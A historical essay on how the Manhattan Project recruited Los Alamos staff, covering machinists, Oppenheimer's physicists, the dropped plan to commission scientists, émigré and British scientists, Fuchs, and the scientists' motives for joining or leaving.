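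After milder methods had failed, the District used its power to overrule employers. In November 1944 it sent out six special recruiting teams, which took machinists even from companies doing other urgent war work. The District had decided not to build family housing for them so late in the war, so it offered each man $100 a month above his pay to leave his family behind and live in a dormitory. It also promised to pay his fare home if he stayed more than six months.

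Of the 219 men recruited in November and December, a third had left by January 1945, and well over half of those had resigned, citing living conditions. Their dormitories were worse than the others on the site, and they complained about the food and the lack of recreation. Hawkins and colleagues add that the machinists saw Los Alamos as "one among many possible war jobs" and had little reason to see it otherwise. Recruiters chose more carefully in a second drive in February, when facilities had improved, and fewer of those men left. At the end of June the two main shops employed 446 men.

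The District had been gentler with electricians in the summer of 1944. Groves worked with the Under Secretary of War, the president of the electricians' union and the contractors' association to have employers lend electricians for 90 days. The plan worked well enough that the District kept using it to find replacements at Oak Ridge. Short loans suited construction because one electrician could take over from another, but a machinist who left Los Alamos took with him what he had learned about the laboratory's unusual parts.

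## Recruiting the first staff of Los Alamos and the dropped plan to make them officers

Oppenheimer began recruiting for a bomb laboratory before he had a site for it or a firm appointment as its director. On 12 October 1942, four days after the date Groves later gave for their first meeting, Oppenheimer wrote to John Manley, the physicist who coordinated the bomb experiments with him, that they should start "absolutely unscrupulous recruiting of anyone we can lay hands on" (Smith and Weiner, *Letters and Recollections*, 1980). By the next summer he had his first staff, most of them physicists whom he or his friends already knew. To get a few of the most important scientists, he had to reopen the question of whether they would be Army officers, on which he had already given way to Groves.

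### What a candidate could learn

Some of the staff already knew what the work was. In July 1942 Oppenheimer had gathered eight theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb would explode, and seven of them later joined Los Alamos. Even this meeting took some secrecy to arrange. Oppenheimer asked John Van Vleck of Harvard to persuade Bethe to come, because he thought Van Vleck would do it better than anyone else. Van Vleck met Bethe in an empty part of Harvard Yard, then used a twenty-five-cent children's telegram with a code phrase such as "Brush your teeth" to report that Bethe had agreed.

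Physicists from outside the project learned much less. Oppenheimer could not disclose the work's purpose or location, and he could not predict how long it would last (Seidel 1993, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*). Smith and Weiner write that it often took an interview with him to persuade a man to uproot his family. He would speak, cautiously but eloquently, of a project that would end the war and bring great benefits in peacetime. When Bethe and his wife Rose asked in December whether they could describe the location in letters, Oppenheimer gave them only the altitude, 7,300 feet, and the region, the Southwest.

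Recruits later received a memorandum, which Los Alamos National Laboratory reprinted in *The Oppenheimer Years* (1983). It carried a warning under the Espionage Act, and a man could discuss it with his wife only if she accepted the same limits. Much of it described scenery, pay and rent. It offered younger scientists $200 a month with a bachelor's degree and $280 with a doctorate. Rent depended on salary, not apartment size, and a scientist earning $400 a month paid $50.

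Most candidates could not judge the project for themselves, so much depended on who vouched for it. Conant recalled that he first got clearance from the head of a candidate's organization, and Oppenheimer then approached the candidate. If the candidate hesitated, Groves, Conant or both wrote to him about how important his sacrifice was to the war effort. Seidel presents this procedure as Conant's answer to Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist responsible for Robert Wilson's group, who protested that Oppenheimer had taken his best people without telling him.

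Oppenheimer had proposed much the same thing earlier. In a letter of 2 November 1942, which the National Security Archive has published, he asked Conant to obtain the release of three men before anyone discussed the laboratory with them, because he thought it inappropriate to approach them or their directors himself. (He admitted that McMillan had already sounded out one of them.) The three were Bacher, the only one who came; Franz Kurie, who had been responsible for the cyclotron at Indiana University; and Raymond Herb, who had designed two accelerators at the University of Wisconsin.

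Conant suggested a substitute for Kurie. Oppenheimer did not know the substitute and agreed to talk to him, but preferred men he knew. He said the work was largely atomic physics, so a specialist in another field would be less useful, and that a small, isolated group needed "some warmth and trust in personal relations", which he could be sure of only with people he had known before.

These people also recruited one another. After Oppenheimer visited the radar laboratory at MIT in mid-December, Bethe tried to recruit two Columbia physicists working there, Rabi and Norman Ramsey. Ramsey said he would come if Rabi did, but he eventually came without him.

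Practical terms also mattered. Bethe wanted the laboratory to buy its equipment independently of the Army and to make salaries less unequal. Rose Bethe asked about stoves, laundry, schools and servants. Oppenheimer replied on 28 December, describing the planned houses, a hospital with a salaried doctor, a café for married couples and a cantina with beer. He told the Bethes that Groves and the post's commander cared little about saving money but a good deal about saving scarce materials and avoiding the attention of Congress. In February he asked the University of California to waive its rule against employing a husband and wife in the same department, partly because some of the physicists were married to each other. Sproul, the University's president, agreed.

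### Whole groups and their machines

Most of the first staff were research groups that had been measuring nuclear properties for Oppenheimer and Manley. To calculate how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, physicists must know how often a neutron of a given energy splits a nucleus, bounces off it or is captured by it. The groups measured this by firing charged particles from an accelerator at a target, which gave off neutrons they could aim at a sample. In 1942 groups at nine institutions were doing this work under a loose arrangement run from Chicago, which Manley later called "really no way to run a program". Their results sometimes conflicted, and they had to ship samples and instructions around the country to find out why.

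Bringing these groups to one place would let them check one another's measurements. Moving whole groups also kept together people who had learned to run a particular machine, and gave the laboratory that machine without having to order one and wait for it. The table follows the list in the Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos, by Hawkins and colleagues.

| Came from | People | Main equipment |
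|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Robert Serber, McMillan and others from Oppenheimer's group; groups under Emilio Segrè and Joseph Kennedy | Chemical and low-temperature apparatus |
| Princeton | Robert Wilson's group; Feynman; J. E. Mack | Harvard's cyclotron, on loan |
| Wisconsin | Joseph McKibben's group | Two Van de Graaff generators |
| Chicago | Manley's group; Edward Teller, Robert Christy, Darol Froman, Alvin Graves | A Cockcroft-Walton accelerator from the University of Illinois |
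| Minnesota | John Williams's group | Electronics and small apparatus |
| Stanford | Felix Bloch, Hans Staub and their group | Electronics and small apparatus |
| Purdue | Marshall Holloway's group | Electronics and small apparatus |

A Van de Graaff generator accelerates particles with a large static charge, and a Cockcroft-Walton machine does so with a circuit that multiplies voltage. The biggest piece of borrowed equipment was Harvard's cyclotron. Wilson's physicists had no machine of this kind to bring, so they went to Harvard, learned to run the cyclotron and took it apart for shipping. Hawkins and colleagues judge that the borrowed equipment let the laboratory start work much earlier than it otherwise could have. Its purchasing channels were new and slow, and it lacked the stocks that laboratories build up over years.

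Oppenheimer wanted Herb, who had designed the Wisconsin generators, to supervise their removal and then take charge of them in New Mexico, but Herb did not come. McKibben came with the generators instead. He was a younger man whom Oppenheimer had judged from a distance to be unsteady, but he proved so reliable that the laboratory gave him a critical last-minute task at the bomb test in July 1945.

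Groups could not always leave at once. Oppenheimer (1943) wrote to Conant on 6 April that Holloway's group would finish its work at Purdue around midsummer. Cornell would readily release the two members who belonged to it, but L. D. P. King and Raemer Schreiber were on Purdue's own staff, and their chairman would probably object. Oppenheimer asked Conant to request their leave immediately, so that Purdue had time to train others to run its cyclotron. He also gave up on recruiting two other men after hearing the arguments for leaving them where they were.

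Others joined individually. The theorist Victor Weisskopf came from the University of Rochester, the metallurgist Cyril Smith from the National Research Council, and Edward Condon from Westinghouse to be Oppenheimer's deputy. But when Wolfgang Pauli, an eminent theorist at Princeton, wondered in May 1943 whether he should take up war research, Oppenheimer advised him against it because Pauli was almost the only physicist left who could keep basic research alive. Oppenheimer suggested, half seriously, that Pauli publish papers under the absent physicists' names so that the enemy would not notice they had stopped publishing. Pauli declined, partly because his funders wanted to see papers under his own name.

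Early plans were for about thirty scientists and their families. Oppenheimer, Manley and McMillan designed the buildings for a scientific staff of about 100, with a somewhat larger total once administrators, technicians and shop workers were included. By 1945 the Special Engineer Detachment alone had 1,800 soldiers, far more than the whole planned staff, though many of them were technicians. Oppenheimer's method of recruiting through friends was enough for a laboratory of 100. Nobody in 1942 foresaw how far the laboratory would have to grow, and the officials who accepted a remote mesa expected its inaccessibility to cause little trouble for a small project.

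### The plan for a laboratory of officers

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to hold Army commissions. He argued that they would eventually handle hazardous material and carry out large experiments with explosives, and that this would require tighter security. Oppenheimer at first agreed and was willing to become an officer himself. According to *Establishing Los Alamos*, a history from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), he accepted Groves's reasoning but feared that a military chain of command would be poorly suited to scientific decisions. Smith and Weiner describe him as a minority of one among the physicists he was consulting.

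He does not seem to have been open about the plan. On 30 January 1943 he met Rabi, Bacher, McMillan and Luis Alvarez, another Berkeley physicist then working on radar, at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Conant attended the early part. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. He recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him" and that they were horrified by the answer.

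The discussion went on all day, and Rabi drew up four conditions with the full agreement of the other three. Oppenheimer reported the conditions to Conant on 1 February.

Rabi's main condition was that the laboratory must not be military. He argued that a staff divided between officers and civilians would quarrel, that social distinctions would make this worse, and that morale would collapse. He was more concerned that the whole laboratory would have to follow any instruction from the scientists' military superiors, and would lose its scientific independence. An officer, unlike a civilian, cannot resign or refuse to carry out a technical decision he thinks is wrong. Oppenheimer failed to persuade the others that no such conflict would arise. Bacher and Bethe had both worked with Army officers on radar, and according to Seidel they thought military rule too inflexible for this kind of research.

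Rabi also wanted the scientists to control the exchange of information, so that the laboratory would set the secrecy rules and the Army could enforce them. Oppenheimer agreed completely, because he thought the scientists would not cooperate otherwise. The Army usually told each person only what his task required, and many of the candidates had already worked under such rules in other war laboratories and thought they did harm.

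Rabi's remaining conditions were that the laboratory be able to buy equipment under an OSRD contract as well as through the Army, and that it get high priority for a few key people. The one it needed most was Dana Mitchell, who had long bought the equipment for Columbia's physics department and whom Oppenheimer had already tried and failed to recruit.

In his letter to Conant, Oppenheimer predicted that if these conditions were not met, he would lose the men from MIT and many who had already agreed to come would have second thoughts. He attributed this to the "solidarity of physicists". Bush agreed with all four conditions but would not overrule Groves, who had authority over the matter. He nevertheless added to the pressure on Groves by refusing to ask any employer to release a man for Los Alamos until the questions were settled.

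### The letter of 25 February 1943

Oppenheimer tried to get the laboratory transferred from the Army to OSRD but, as he told Rabi, "did not get to first base". Bush did not want to alter an arrangement that rested on a presidential directive, and he thought OSRD was not strong enough at the time to take on the responsibility. The compromise was the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), which set out the laboratory's organization.

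The letter opens by permitting Oppenheimer to show it to the people he was trying to recruit, provided they kept even the laboratory's organization and personnel secret. It therefore served as a recruiting document, and its wording suits that purpose. It calls the bomb "an instrument of war" with the code name Projectile S-1-T and does not mention uranium or fission.

The clauses about status divide the work into two periods. During the first, for experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a University of California contract much like OSRD's usual ones, and draft deferments would follow OSRD's practice. Once large and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than 1 January 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be "composed of commissioned officers". Groves and Conant expected to offer commissions to many of the civilians, but nobody would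 have to accept one.

This promise was weaker than it might seem. If all the staff were to be officers, a scientist who refused a commission would presumably have to leave. Groves and Conant also wrote that "many" of the civilians would get offers, which left the Army free to choose among them. The scientists had no guarantee beyond the end of 1943, about ten months away.

The letter also explains who was in charge. President Roosevelt had given the project the highest priority, and it was under a Military Policy Committee with Bush as chairman, Conant as his deputy, and a general and an admiral as members. Groves had executive responsibility under that committee. Physicists who had never heard of Groves would have known Bush and Conant by reputation, and some had worked for them at OSRD. Conant also guaranteed the laboratory "complete access to the scientific world".

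The letter's clauses on authority gave Rabi much of what he wanted on information. They made Oppenheimer responsible, with the advice of his staff, for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians and their families. He had to keep Groves and Conant informed only as far as their own work required. An Army commanding officer would report directly to Groves and be responsible for the soldiers, living conditions and keeping out trespassers. His guards would enforce "the secrecy precautions deemed necessary by the Scientific Director". The letter does not explicitly grant a right to free discussion inside the laboratory, but Hawkins and colleagues interpret the secrecy clause as a guarantee that the military would not control what the scientists told one another.

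Groves and Conant provided no procedure for settling a dispute between the director and the commanding officer. Instead, they called for the closest cooperation and pointed to their own good relations as an example. In practice, appeals went to Groves, to whom both men answered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *University Partners* (2014) quotes Robert Wilson's account of one early quarrel. Wilson noticed that the wires for the cyclotron building were too thin to carry the power it needed. The lieutenant colonel in charge resisted the change, so Oppenheimer wrote to Groves, and the officer was eventually posted to the South Pacific. This is one side's account, but Groves evidently did not automatically back rank against technical judgment.

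The letter met two of Rabi's four conditions, the one on purchasing in full and the one on secrecy for the most part. It only postponed the military laboratory, and it does not mention particular staff. Mitchell came and made a success of purchasing, but Alexander Allen, the MIT man Rabi's group had suggested as an organizer, did not come.

### Bacher's and Rabi's answers

Oppenheimer sent Rabi the letter on 26 February and frankly described its defects. He wrote that he did not know whether the arrangements would work, but was willing to try them. He knew that Rabi had personal reasons for refusing to join, some of them moral, so he asked him only to attend a conference in April and to use his influence to persuade Bethe and Bacher to come.

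Rabi stayed at MIT as associate director of the radar laboratory. At a planning meeting on 6 March, Oppenheimer reported that Rabi had offered half his time for free. Rabi became a consultant and was later heavily involved in the work. Oppenheimer also kept his distance from the Army at first, and wanted neither Groves nor Conant at the April conference, which he regarded as purely scientific. But he told the planning meeting that if the scientists handled secrecy badly, the Army would clamp down so hard that many of them would leave.

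The conference, in the second half of April, was also part of the recruiting. Serber's lectures brought the newcomers up to date on the physics, and guests who had not yet joined could judge the project for themselves. In Martin Sherwin's *Robert Bacher's Interview* (1983), Bacher recalled that he and Rabi went back to MIT and told Lee DuBridge, the radar laboratory's director, that the chance of finishing a bomb in time to affect the war was about fifty-fifty. Bacher thought most nuclear physicists outside the project would have put it far lower.

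Even so, Bacher turned down Oppenheimer's first offer. According to an account from Caltech, where Bacher later worked, he was unsure what his role would be and whether the country should put resources into a bomb rather than other weapons such as radar. Oppenheimer replied on 28 April with a memorandum offering him the direction of all experimental physics, the first seat on the laboratory's governing board and considerable freedom to hire engineers. Oppenheimer had already talked to several of the physicists Bacher would direct, and he pressed Bacher to accept at once, even though Bacher could not leave MIT before mid-June.

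Bacher accepted the job in a letter that also served as his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. He moved to Los Alamos in June. The historian Sherwin later understood him to mean that he would have quit if he were put in uniform. Bacher corrected him, saying he objected to a military project as such because "you could not run it that way."

The plan to make the scientists officers was never carried out. According to Hawkins and colleagues, officials dropped it because the difficulties they had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. Bacher thought Groves had come round to the scientists' view and said that, as far as he knew, Groves never mentioned the subject again. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission found no evidence that he did. No known document records Groves giving up the idea, so his reasons have to be inferred. One was probably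 Bacher's resignation. Groves could have ordered the change at any time from January 1944, but he would have immediately lost his head of experimental physics and perhaps others who felt the same way. Bacher became even harder to replace in August 1944, when the laboratory turned to implosion and he took charge of the division working on the bomb's physics.

### How much the concession mattered

Bacher's case is the clearest evidence that the concession brought people in. He put his condition in writing and came only after Groves and Conant had made their promise. Bethe, who shared his doubts about Army control, came too and led the Theoretical Division. Alvarez joined later, so of the four men who drew up the conditions at the Biltmore, only Rabi never joined the staff.

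The concession alone was not enough. Bacher refused when he was first offered a job in April, two months after the letter. A clearly defined role and a better estimate of the bomb's chances seem to have helped change his mind. Seidel writes that Bacher had already agreed by January 1943, but Oppenheimer's memorandum of 28 April shows that he had not. Rabi, who wrote the conditions, got much of what he asked for but still did not join the staff.

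Seidel also reports that only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came to Los Alamos. He does not say how he counted them or how many refused before the letter existed. In the cases he explains, another employer would not let the physicist go. Harvard kept Van Vleck, though Conant was its president, and Lawrence would not release Kurie. Bloch came but left for radar work, and Condon soon resigned over Groves's secrecy rules. Civilian status could not have prevented any of these losses.

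The groups already working on the bomb are harder to judge. Many of their members had agreed to come before the letter, which might mean that they did not mind commissions, or that they did not know about the plan, if Oppenheimer was as slow to mention it to them as he was to Bacher. The only evidence of their views is his prediction that they would have second thoughts, which he made while arguing for the concession. In the same letter, he conceded that he might have got a laboratory going without it, "more or less", with considerable delay.

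The concession probably made little difference to the number of recruits, but it mattered a great deal for a few of the people who would lead the laboratory, and therefore for how soon work could start. Groves gave up little, since he kept control of the site, the guards and the commanding officer, and Oppenheimer still answered to him. The laboratory still ended up with the mixed staff that Rabi had warned about, though in a form he had not described, with enlisted men working alongside the civilian scientists.

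## Émigré physicists, fear of a German bomb, and reasons to join or leave

Several of the physicists Oppenheimer worked hardest to recruit, including Bethe, Bloch and Weisskopf, had begun their careers in Europe and left because of Hitler. They had more reason than most Americans to fear a German bomb. They were also foreigners, or had been until recently, and the Army was slow to trust foreigners with secrets.

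### Who the émigrés were

The table lists nine of the best-known émigrés in the order in which they settled in the United States.

| Physicist | Came from | Arrived | Main post on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Wigner | Hungary, via Germany | 1930 | Head of theory at Chicago |
| Felix Bloch | Switzerland, via Germany | 1934 | Research group at Stanford, then Los Alamos |
| Hans Bethe | Germany, via England | 1935 | Head of theory at Los Alamos |
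| James Franck | Germany, via Denmark | 1935 | Head of chemistry at Chicago |
| Edward Teller | Hungary, via Germany and England | 1935 | Theorist at Chicago, then Los Alamos |
| Victor Weisskopf | Austria, via Denmark | 1937 | Bethe's deputy at Los Alamos |
| Leo Szilard | Hungary, via Germany and England | 1938 | Chief physicist at Chicago |
| Emilio Segrè | Italy | 1938 | Group leader at Los Alamos |
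| Enrico Fermi | Italy | 1939 | Head of reactor physics at Chicago, then associate director at Los Alamos |

Most of them had lost their jobs or expected to. In April 1933 the new Nazi government began removing Jews from state employment, which in Germany included university posts. The University of Tübingen dismissed Bethe, who did not consider himself Jewish but had a Jewish mother. Franck, a Nobel laureate whose service in the First World War exempted him from dismissal, resigned in protest. Weisskopf found few university jobs open to Jews, so he learned English and published in America, which eventually enabled him to emigrate, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Italy adopted its own racial laws in 1938. Segrè lost his chair at Palermo, and Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, collected his Nobel Prize in Stockholm that December and sailed for New York instead of going home. Wigner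 had left earlier, for a job at Princeton.

American universities had hired these physicists for ordinary teaching and research. Even Fermi, the last to arrive, had been in the country for almost three years by the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government therefore had to give them security clearances but did not have to bring them over, whereas a state recruiting foreign AI researchers today would depend on its visa rules.

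### Their share of the senior posts

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the proportion of refugees among the project's most famous names as "startling". Refugees held a smaller share of the senior posts, and that share varied a great deal with the kind of work. One can estimate it by checking the Physics History Network's lists of leaders against the museum's *List of European Refugees*, which is generous enough to include Rabi, whose parents brought him to New York as a baby.

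At Chicago in 1942, only five of the 44 people on the Network's list were refugees: Fermi, Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Bethe. But Fermi led the physics group and Wigner led the theorists. When Franck took over chemistry, refugees headed all three of the laboratory's main lines of research.

Two refugees, Bethe and Fermi, led two of the seven divisions that Los Alamos had after August 1944. The count is three if it includes George Kistiakowsky, the head of explosives, who had left Russia after its civil war but is not on the museum's list. The divisions contained 54 numbered groups, not counting the subgroups in explosives, and refugees led eight of them (about 15 percent) at some point.

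Seven of those eight groups were in the four divisions that did mainly physics and theory, where refugees led about a quarter of the groups. The other three divisions handled ordnance, explosives, and chemistry and metallurgy. Only one of their 28 groups had a refugee leader, the chemist Gerhart Friedlander.

Published figures for Jewish staff include people born in America as well as émigrés. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Jews made up about two-thirds of the Theoretical Division's leadership in May 1945, and its article *A note on the door* counts six Jewish names among eight leaders. But Feynman, Serber and Joseph Hirschfelder were born in America. Intermountain Histories' *Jewish Contribution to the Manhattan Project* reports that 18 of the division's 86 members were Jewish. The laboratory also says that at least half of the Jewish physicists at Los Alamos had come to America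 to escape persecution.

Wellerstein doubts that the bomb project would have worked without its German, Hungarian and Italian scientists. He is probably right that Los Alamos and Chicago would have been much weaker, since Fermi, Wigner and Bethe led work that everything else depended on. But Americans did most of the explosives engineering and the chemistry, which took up much of the last year. Losing the refugees would certainly have delayed the bomb, but no one knows whether it would have prevented it.

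### Clearing an enemy alien

Foreigners found it much harder to join radar research than uranium research, probably in part because radar already worked in 1940 and the armed services treated its details as military secrets. Fission research had been published, the refugees understood it as well as anyone, and few officials expected it to affect the war.

The physics department at the University of Birmingham in England, where Boot and Randall invented the magnetron, worked on both radar and uranium. Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, could not join the radar work because he was an enemy alien, a citizen of a country at war with Britain, so he thought about uranium with Rudolf Peierls, a theorist from Germany. Early in 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, and their memorandum led to the British bomb project.

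In the United States, citizenship seems to have mattered more than birthplace. Bethe became a citizen in 1941 and then worked at the MIT Radiation Laboratory. Fermi, although one of the world's leading experts on neutrons, did not become a citizen until 1944.

Bush does not seem to have doubted Fermi's loyalty, but in September 1940 he wrote that he was giving Fermi no information until he heard what the Army thought, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)*. In July 1941 Bush reported that it had taken "a good deal of protest" to get the Army to clear Fermi at all, and then only for a subordinate role in a small part of the work at Columbia.

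Fermi and Szilard also needed 90-day permits to travel within the United States, and Fermi's covered only New York, Washington, Chicago, Princeton and Beverly, Massachusetts. Compton thought this was ridiculous, but Conant did not want to press the matter. Fermi was not yet strictly an enemy alien, because the United States did not go to war with Italy until that December.

Bush obtained full clearance for him late in 1942, when Fermi was finishing the first reactor. Bush used the case to argue that uranium work needed a security system independent of the Army's and the Navy's. He also cited Oppenheimer and Compton, both born in America, whom he expected the services to reject because of causes they had supported. Wellerstein thinks the independence of Groves's organization then let Groves do things that OSRD had found much harder.

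Even after clearing Fermi, the Army barred him from flying and gave him a bodyguard who was also his driver. His wife Laura later wrote that a "wise mother" might have chosen Groves's rules for a teenage daughter. In 1944 officials still worried that he would take the project's secrets back to Italy after the war.

On 14 November 1946, Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, who was about to take over the project as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He said he had cleared people despite "considerable doubt" about their character, associations and loyalty, because their knowledge was vital and some had started work before investigators finished checking them. He now saw no reason to keep these people.

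Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of these people on long after Hiroshima, so he could not have thought them very dangerous. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, thinks each man was trying to shift the blame to the other. Groves may therefore have overstated his doubts, but the Fermi case fits his explanation that he cleared people because the need for them was greater than the suspicion.

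### The British Mission

Other foreign scientists came under an agreement between governments. Britain had started work on a bomb before the United States, but too many of its physicists were doing other urgent war work for it to build one alone. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together more closely, and a joint committee in Washington decided to send many of Britain's scientists to American laboratories. Frisch and Ernest Titterton reached Los Alamos in December.

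James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, arrived early in 1944 to lead the British Mission. At first it was unclear whether the British would work as a team on problems Chadwick chose, but they joined existing groups and eventually worked in nearly every division. Hawkins, in the Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos, counts seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five specialists in explosives and two in electronics. Chadwick left after a few months, and Peierls took over.

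Five of these 19 scientists are on the museum's list of refugees: Frisch, Peierls, George Placzek, Joseph Rotblat and Klaus Fuchs. The Mission therefore gave refugees a second way into the project. The Mission's most famous visitor was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped to Britain that autumn. He came to Los Alamos several times as a consultant under the name Nicholas Baker. Hawkins credits him with reviving neglected experiments on fission and improving the scientists' cooperation with the Army.

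Historians still disagree about how much the British contributed. *Crucial?*, a paper on the question, quotes an assessment of their technical and engineering help as "practically nil", and comments that few members of the British Mission would have agreed. The assessment seems too harsh for Los Alamos, where the physicists had little experience with the fluid dynamics they needed to understand implosion. The British consultant Geoffrey Taylor showed them that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier. Hawkins says this affected the design of the bomb.

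### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and become a British subject in 1942. He had worked under Peierls on the British project, and in August 1944 he joined him at Los Alamos, where Peierls's group studied implosion theory. Throughout this time he was passing what he knew to the Soviet Union, and in 1945 he described the plutonium bomb to his courier. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Pat Sherr, the wife of a Los Alamos physicist, remembered him as "a quiet, pleasant man" who had babysat for her family (Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*).

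The Americans had relied on the British to check him. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, notes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves had clashed with the official who processed the Mission's staff over background checks on some of them. Groves evidently saw the weakness in the arrangement but accepted it. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that project officials writing their internal history in 1944 still believed they had stopped any substantial leak.

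Barring foreigners would not have kept the secret, although Fuchs is the best argument for doing so. Clarence Hiskey, an American chemist, told a Soviet contact about a powerful radioactive bomb in March 1942 and later worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes a long Soviet effort to recruit him, which failed because he was already working for someone else. Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York, passed on secrets from Los Alamos. Wellerstein counts Fuchs among the people whose absence would have hurt the project. The project could have investigated Fuchs better without giving up Peierls, Frisch or Fermi.

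### Why people joined

Most testimony about the scientists' motives dates from decades after the project. They could not discuss the work in ordinary letters in 1943, and after Hiroshima they had reason to explain themselves. The few wartime statements are therefore valuable, even though most of their writers were trying to persuade somebody.

Fear of a German bomb is the motive best supported by evidence from the time. Einstein warned Roosevelt about such a bomb in his 1939 letter. When Oppenheimer sent Rabi the Groves-Conant terms on 26 February 1943, he wrote that he saw the bomb mainly as a military weapon and that the Nazis left the Allies no choice about developing it (letter printed in Smith and Weiner). In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues at Chicago wrote that until recently they had feared a German atomic attack, and that a counterattack might have been the only defense.

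Rotblat, a Polish physicist, described the same fear 40 years later. He had gone to Liverpool in 1939 to work with Chadwick, and he persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, reprints the passage, where Rotblat insists that he never imagined using the bomb, even against Germany. The petition and Rotblat's recollection both describe a German attack as the danger, but the petition's signers did not rule out using a bomb in return.

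Some of the refugees had relatives in danger. Rotblat's wife, Tola, was too ill to travel when he left Warsaw in August 1939. Her last letter reached him that December, and she did not survive the war. Many of Placzek's relatives died in the Holocaust. The danger to their families surely made these refugees want to defeat Germany, but it does not explain why they chose the bomb over other war work. Many Americans on the staff must also have had brothers and friends in uniform, although few gave that as their reason for joining.

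The physics attracted people too. Physicists were already arguing about this in 1943, as Oppenheimer's letter to Rabi shows. Rabi had objected to making a bomb the culmination of three centuries of physics, and Oppenheimer answered that he would feel differently if he saw the project that way. His wording suggests he was uneasy about being thought to enjoy the work. He also seems to have wanted a part in the war. Los Alamos National Laboratory's collection on the Oppenheimer years includes a line dated Berkeley, 1941, presumably his, in which the writer promises not to refuse a job that he could do really well and that needed doing.

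Robert Wilson, who brought the Princeton group with him, told an interviewer in 1982 that he had been a pacifist before the war and had worried about the work from the start (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*). He was about 27 and admired Oppenheimer, who made him feel "about a foot taller". When Wilson asked why the Russians were not involved, Oppenheimer changed the subject. Wilson joined anyway, which suggests that the people and the scientific problem mattered a good deal to him.

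Rabi's refusal suggests that the German threat does not fully explain why physicists joined the bomb project. He was Jewish and wanted to defeat Germany, but he stayed with radar. Fear of Germany was a good reason to do war work, but a physicist who chose the bomb also had to think it could be ready in time, and Rabi had put the chance at about even.

Lise Meitner turned down a position at Los Alamos, while her nephew Frisch accepted one. Meitner had worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin until she fled the Nazis in 1938, and a few months later she and Frisch explained how a nucleus could split. Both were Austrian refugees with the same understanding of the physics and good reason to fear Hitler, but they disagreed about whether that justified building the weapon.

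### When the German threat ended

If fear of Germany had been the main reason to stay, people should have started leaving when they learned that Germany had no bomb, but the news spread slowly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, but they did little to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Norris says that Groves became convinced at the end of November or in early December 1944, and that he tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working.

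In *Rotblat Account*, taken from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalled a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos in March 1944, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat because the Soviet Union was an ally and its soldiers were dying in large numbers. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave.

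The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could disprove most of it because the agents had given dates for conversations that never happened. The chief admitted the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

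Some historians doubt parts of this account. Wellerstein finds Groves's remark almost "too perfect", though not implausible. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge, so he could well have made the remark. But Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. He later explained that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

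Rotblat may also have been under pressure to leave. He had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves admitted him only after Chadwick intervened. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. Late in 1944, French scientists who had worked with the British in Canada wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a communist. This caused a dispute with Groves, which gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who was not British from the Mission. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account "but no less noble".

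Both explanations can be true, since Rotblat could have asked to leave for moral reasons and found Chadwick glad to agree. He went back to Liverpool, where for several years he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's bomb, so his break with weapons was less complete than his article suggests. Even so, his is the only departure from Los Alamos usually attributed to conscience.

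### Wilson's meeting

Rotblat had left Wilson's cyclotron group over a question that Wilson would soon raise himself. Wilson recalled that early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget". Oppenheimer warned him that military intelligence would cause him trouble. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

About twenty people met in the cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the conference to found the United Nations would open in San Francisco on 25 April. He argued that the delegates needed to know atomic bombs were possible before they organized the peace, and that otherwise the Army might keep the weapon secret afterward. The group agreed that the laboratory should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

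Wilson recalled this 37 years later and could date the meeting only to between January and April. Still, his account shows how easily a new reason could replace the old one. The scientists had joined to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb, and now they were finishing it so that the United States could not keep it secret. They also missed the deadline on which the argument depended, because the test came in July, after the conference had ended. Nobody seems to have proposed stopping work because the deadline had passed.

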